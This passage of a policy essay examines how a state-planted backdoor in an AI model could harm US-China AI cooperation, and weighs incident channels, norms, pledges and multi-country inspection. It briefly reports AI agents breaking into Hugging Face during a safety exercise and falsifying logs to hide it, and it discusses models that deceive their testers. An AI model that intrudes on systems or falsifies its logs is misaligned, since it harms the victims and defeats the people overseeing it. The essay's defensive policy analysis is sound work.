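Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that a government could mistake a technical failure for deliberate hostility and retaliate. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that officials may have little time or information to tell the two apart.

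An exposed implant could increase this risk by making a government more suspicious before any intrusion occurs. Suppose a government believes that 5 percent of serious intrusions by foreign AI agents are deliberate. It then suffers an intrusion, and the evidence is four times as likely after a deliberate attack as after an accident. The odds of an attack rise from 5:95 to 20:95, a probability of about 17 percent. If an exposed implant had already raised the government's starting estimate to 30 percent, the same evidence would raise the odds from 30:70 to 120:70, a probability of about 63 percent, and the government would consider an attack more likely than an accident.

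Accidents can look hostile. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing would have had little reason to believe that nobody had ordered it.

Developers may also prefer to blame an intruder for a fault in their own model. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. That may well be true, but outsiders had only the company's word for it. Once people know that states plant backdoors in models, a developer whose model deceives its testers could blame foreign sabotage and avoid asking whether its own training had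 taught the model to deceive.

A state that planted an implant could describe it as misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend. Intent is hard to prove, so safety researchers might spend months looking for a training fault that doesn't exist.

### Turning to domestic models

Alibaba moved its staff to its own programming tool, and the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek. No one had shown in either case that a state had planted a backdoor. *Global Times* concluded from the Claude Code dispute that China needed "independent and controllable" technology across its entire supply chain. A proven implant would strengthen this argument in every country able to build its own models, and other countries would have to decide whose models to risk using.

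Safety research would suffer if outsiders could no longer examine these models or compare test results. Defenders could also lose useful tools. According to Xiao, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the attack on Hugging Face. An American company that had banned Chinese models could not have used it.

When countries rely on separate models, a single implant reaches fewer users, so a country that builds its own model for military or government use may be making a sensible choice. It could still share test methods and incident reports with countries that use other models.

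### Cooperation without trust

An exposed implant would not necessarily end cooperation. In 1984 NSA found Soviet bugs inside 16 electric typewriters at American diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad, where they recorded what typists wrote. The discovery became public the next year, and in August 1985 the United States halted work on its new embassy in Moscow because the structure was full of listening devices. The United States and the Soviet Union still signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987, which eliminated a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases.

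The two sides could make this agreement because inspectors could count missiles and watch crews destroy them. Checking a model for hidden behaviour is much harder. However, AI agreements can start with commitments that require less verification. In November 2024, six months after the failed talks in Geneva, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can check whether the other complies, but both have a strong interest in preventing an accidental nuclear war.

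Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled partly on the two countries' 1998 military maritime agreement. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks if both see a practical benefit. The maritime talks have lasted, but China cancelled them in August 2022 after U.S. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. An exposed implant could cause a similar break just when both governments most needed to talk.

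Exposure can also create demand for verification. After the Snowden disclosures, the researchers Matthew Green and Kenneth White crowdfunded an independent audit of TrueCrypt, a popular disk-encryption program. The auditors reported in 2015 that they had found no evidence of a deliberate backdoor. An exposed AI implant might likewise persuade buyers to demand training records and governments to pay for better detection. The usefulness of these checks would depend on the available methods, which are much weaker for language models than for a disk-encryption program.

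The Claude Code dispute provides some recent evidence. In early September, Xiao listed it among the "reciprocal actions" that could undermine the planned talks between China and the United States, but the talks went ahead later that month. However, the dispute concerned a company's tracking code, and a proven operation by an intelligence agency would strain cooperation more.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

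Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides discussed an American proposal to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. After a summit in Washington a few days later, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence".

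Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for alerts and assign technical staff. He expected the channel's survival to depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

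Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said in an interview that they had also agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. No written statement from the meeting includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous". Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

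An exposed implant would therefore affect these arrangements before they were well established. The channel is also better suited to accidents, which both sides want to stop, than to implants. A government that found an implant in a rival's model could send an alert, but that would reveal how it found the implant and give the rival time to hide others. It might prefer to warn only its own agencies.

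Friendly governments have more cooperation to lose. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States formed a network of AI safety institutes. Its members compare test methods and have tested models together. China does not belong to it. Britain's institute also depends on American companies voluntarily letting it test models before release. If one of those models turned out to contain a US government implant, the other members would have to ask whether their American colleagues had known. The split over the NSA's ciphers at ISO suggests allies would ask this openly.

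### Norms and pledges

Governments have already agreed in general terms that they should not plant backdoors. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, adopted voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace. Under one of them, states should protect the supply chain of digital products and seek to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions". The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the group's report.

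The wording covers an implant in an AI model reasonably well, but it does not define "harmful" or provide for inspections. Outsiders can check whether a country has passed a law against hidden functions, but not whether its intelligence agencies are exempt in practice. In 2020, five years after the wording was agreed, investigators found a backdoor in updates that the American company SolarWinds had sent to about 18,000 customers. The United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Russia denied it.

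The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a private group of former officials and experts, proposed a more direct rule in 2018, under which neither states nor companies should tamper with products during development or production if this could "substantially impair the stability of cyberspace". The commission explained in its commentary that the rule would still allow a state to tamper with a limited number of devices for espionage.

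Under this exception, a state could claim that a backdoor with a rare trigger was targeted, even if millions of people used the model. The changed constant in Juniper's firewalls shows that a backdoor intended for one party can end up serving another, which is an argument against that claim. A better rule for AI would prohibit any tampering with a model that the public can use, however narrow the trigger. Investigators who had a clean original could then establish a violation by comparing it with the suspect file, without judging how much harm the change had done. They would still need other evidence to identify the culprit.

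Two governments could also make a mutual pledge. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its country's companies. The American security company FireEye later reported far fewer intrusions by Chinese groups, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the pledge. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise, which China denied. Security companies could at least count intrusions, because they investigated the victims' networks, whereas a dormant implant produces no activity to count.

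China's own pledge, the Global Initiative on Data Security, announced in 2020, would prohibit companies from installing backdoors to obtain users' data or control their systems. It deals with companies' conduct, but the main worry abroad is that the Chinese state will order them to install a backdoor. A stronger pledge would also cover such orders and let companies disclose any they received. If this became law, foreigners could read the text and see whether companies ever disclosed an order, but a lack of disclosures would prove little because Chinese courts do not reliably protect companies from the government.

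A pledge not to plant backdoors may have some value even if nobody can verify it. If evidence of an implant later came out, the government would have to answer for breaking its promise as well as for the implant. The pledge would deter only a government that thought somebody might eventually prove its involvement.

### Inspection by several parties

Britain has tried inspecting a suspected supplier's products. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared staff examined its telecommunications equipment under the supervision of British officials. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious faults in Huawei's software, which British experts attributed to poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state. The inspectors also had trouble confirming that the source code they examined was the code running in British networks. In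 2020 Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks after new American sanctions made the company's future supply of chips uncertain.

AI inspectors would face the same problem of confirming that users get what was inspected. Checksums can settle this for a weights file, but a company that hosts its own model would also have to prove which file it was using to serve customers, and the inspectors would still need to find the implant.

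Using inspectors from several countries reduces the need to trust any one of them. Suppose three inspectors examine a model independently. Each detects an implant half the time and wrongly flags a clean model 5 percent of the time. The table shows what happens under different rules, including when one inspector lies to protect their own country's implant or to discredit a rival's clean model.

| Inspectors needed to declare an implant | Implant found, all honest | Implant found, one always clears it | Clean model accused, all honest | Clean model accused, one always accuses it |
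|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 88% | 75% | 14% | 100% |
| Any two | 50% | 25% | 0.7% | 10% |
| All three | 13% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.3% |

A hostile government can condemn any model if one inspector is enough for a finding, and the country that planted the implant can always block a finding if all three must agree. Requiring two is a reasonable compromise, but a dishonest inspector can still halve the chance of detection. The real chance would probably be lower still, because inspectors who use the same published tools tend to miss the same implants. The inspectors should therefore publish evidence that others can test, such as a working trigger, along with their verdict.

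The developer also needs protection from the inspectors, who might copy the weights. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem, because measuring a warhead can reveal its design. From 2007 Britain and Norway developed a device that would measure a sealed container and display only whether it had passed. They designed it together so that neither had to trust a machine built by the other. Inspectors could similarly examine a model on an isolated computer that they and the developer had checked together, and take away only agreed results. This would protect the weights, but the public could not judge the quality of the test from a pass alone.

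Inspectors could learn more by watching the training itself. They could check the data and repeat parts of the run from a public seed, although they could still miss poisoned data that looked harmless. Developers would have to agree to this before training began, when nobody yet suspected them.

### Why recovery may be harder than it was for NIST

NIST had already approved substitutes for Dual_EC_DRBG, but a company that discovered an implant in its AI model would probably have no replacement with the same abilities. Its customers might have spent months adapting the model, and other developers might have trained their own models on its answers. No public record would list all the models derived from it, and attempts to remove the implant might fail.

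A government that distrusted an AI developer could test the developer's replacement model, but it would learn less from a passing result than cryptographers learned from examining NIST's other algorithms. It would therefore have to rely more on the developer's assurances, even though it no longer trusted them.

NIST also recovered partly because people could blame NSA instead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American institute that tests AI models, is part of NIST. When the Commerce Department renamed the centre in June 2025, the department told it to look for backdoors in foreign models and to work with the intelligence agencies. Such cooperation makes sense for finding implants. But if an American implant came to light, foreign governments would ask whether the centre had missed it or helped hide it, and NIST's separate mission would be a less convincing defence than it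 was in 2013.

AI developers replace their products quickly, which gives them one advantage over NIST in 2013. A model with an implant might disappear from most services within two years. The suspicion would probably last longer, because the same company, under the same government, would have trained its replacement.
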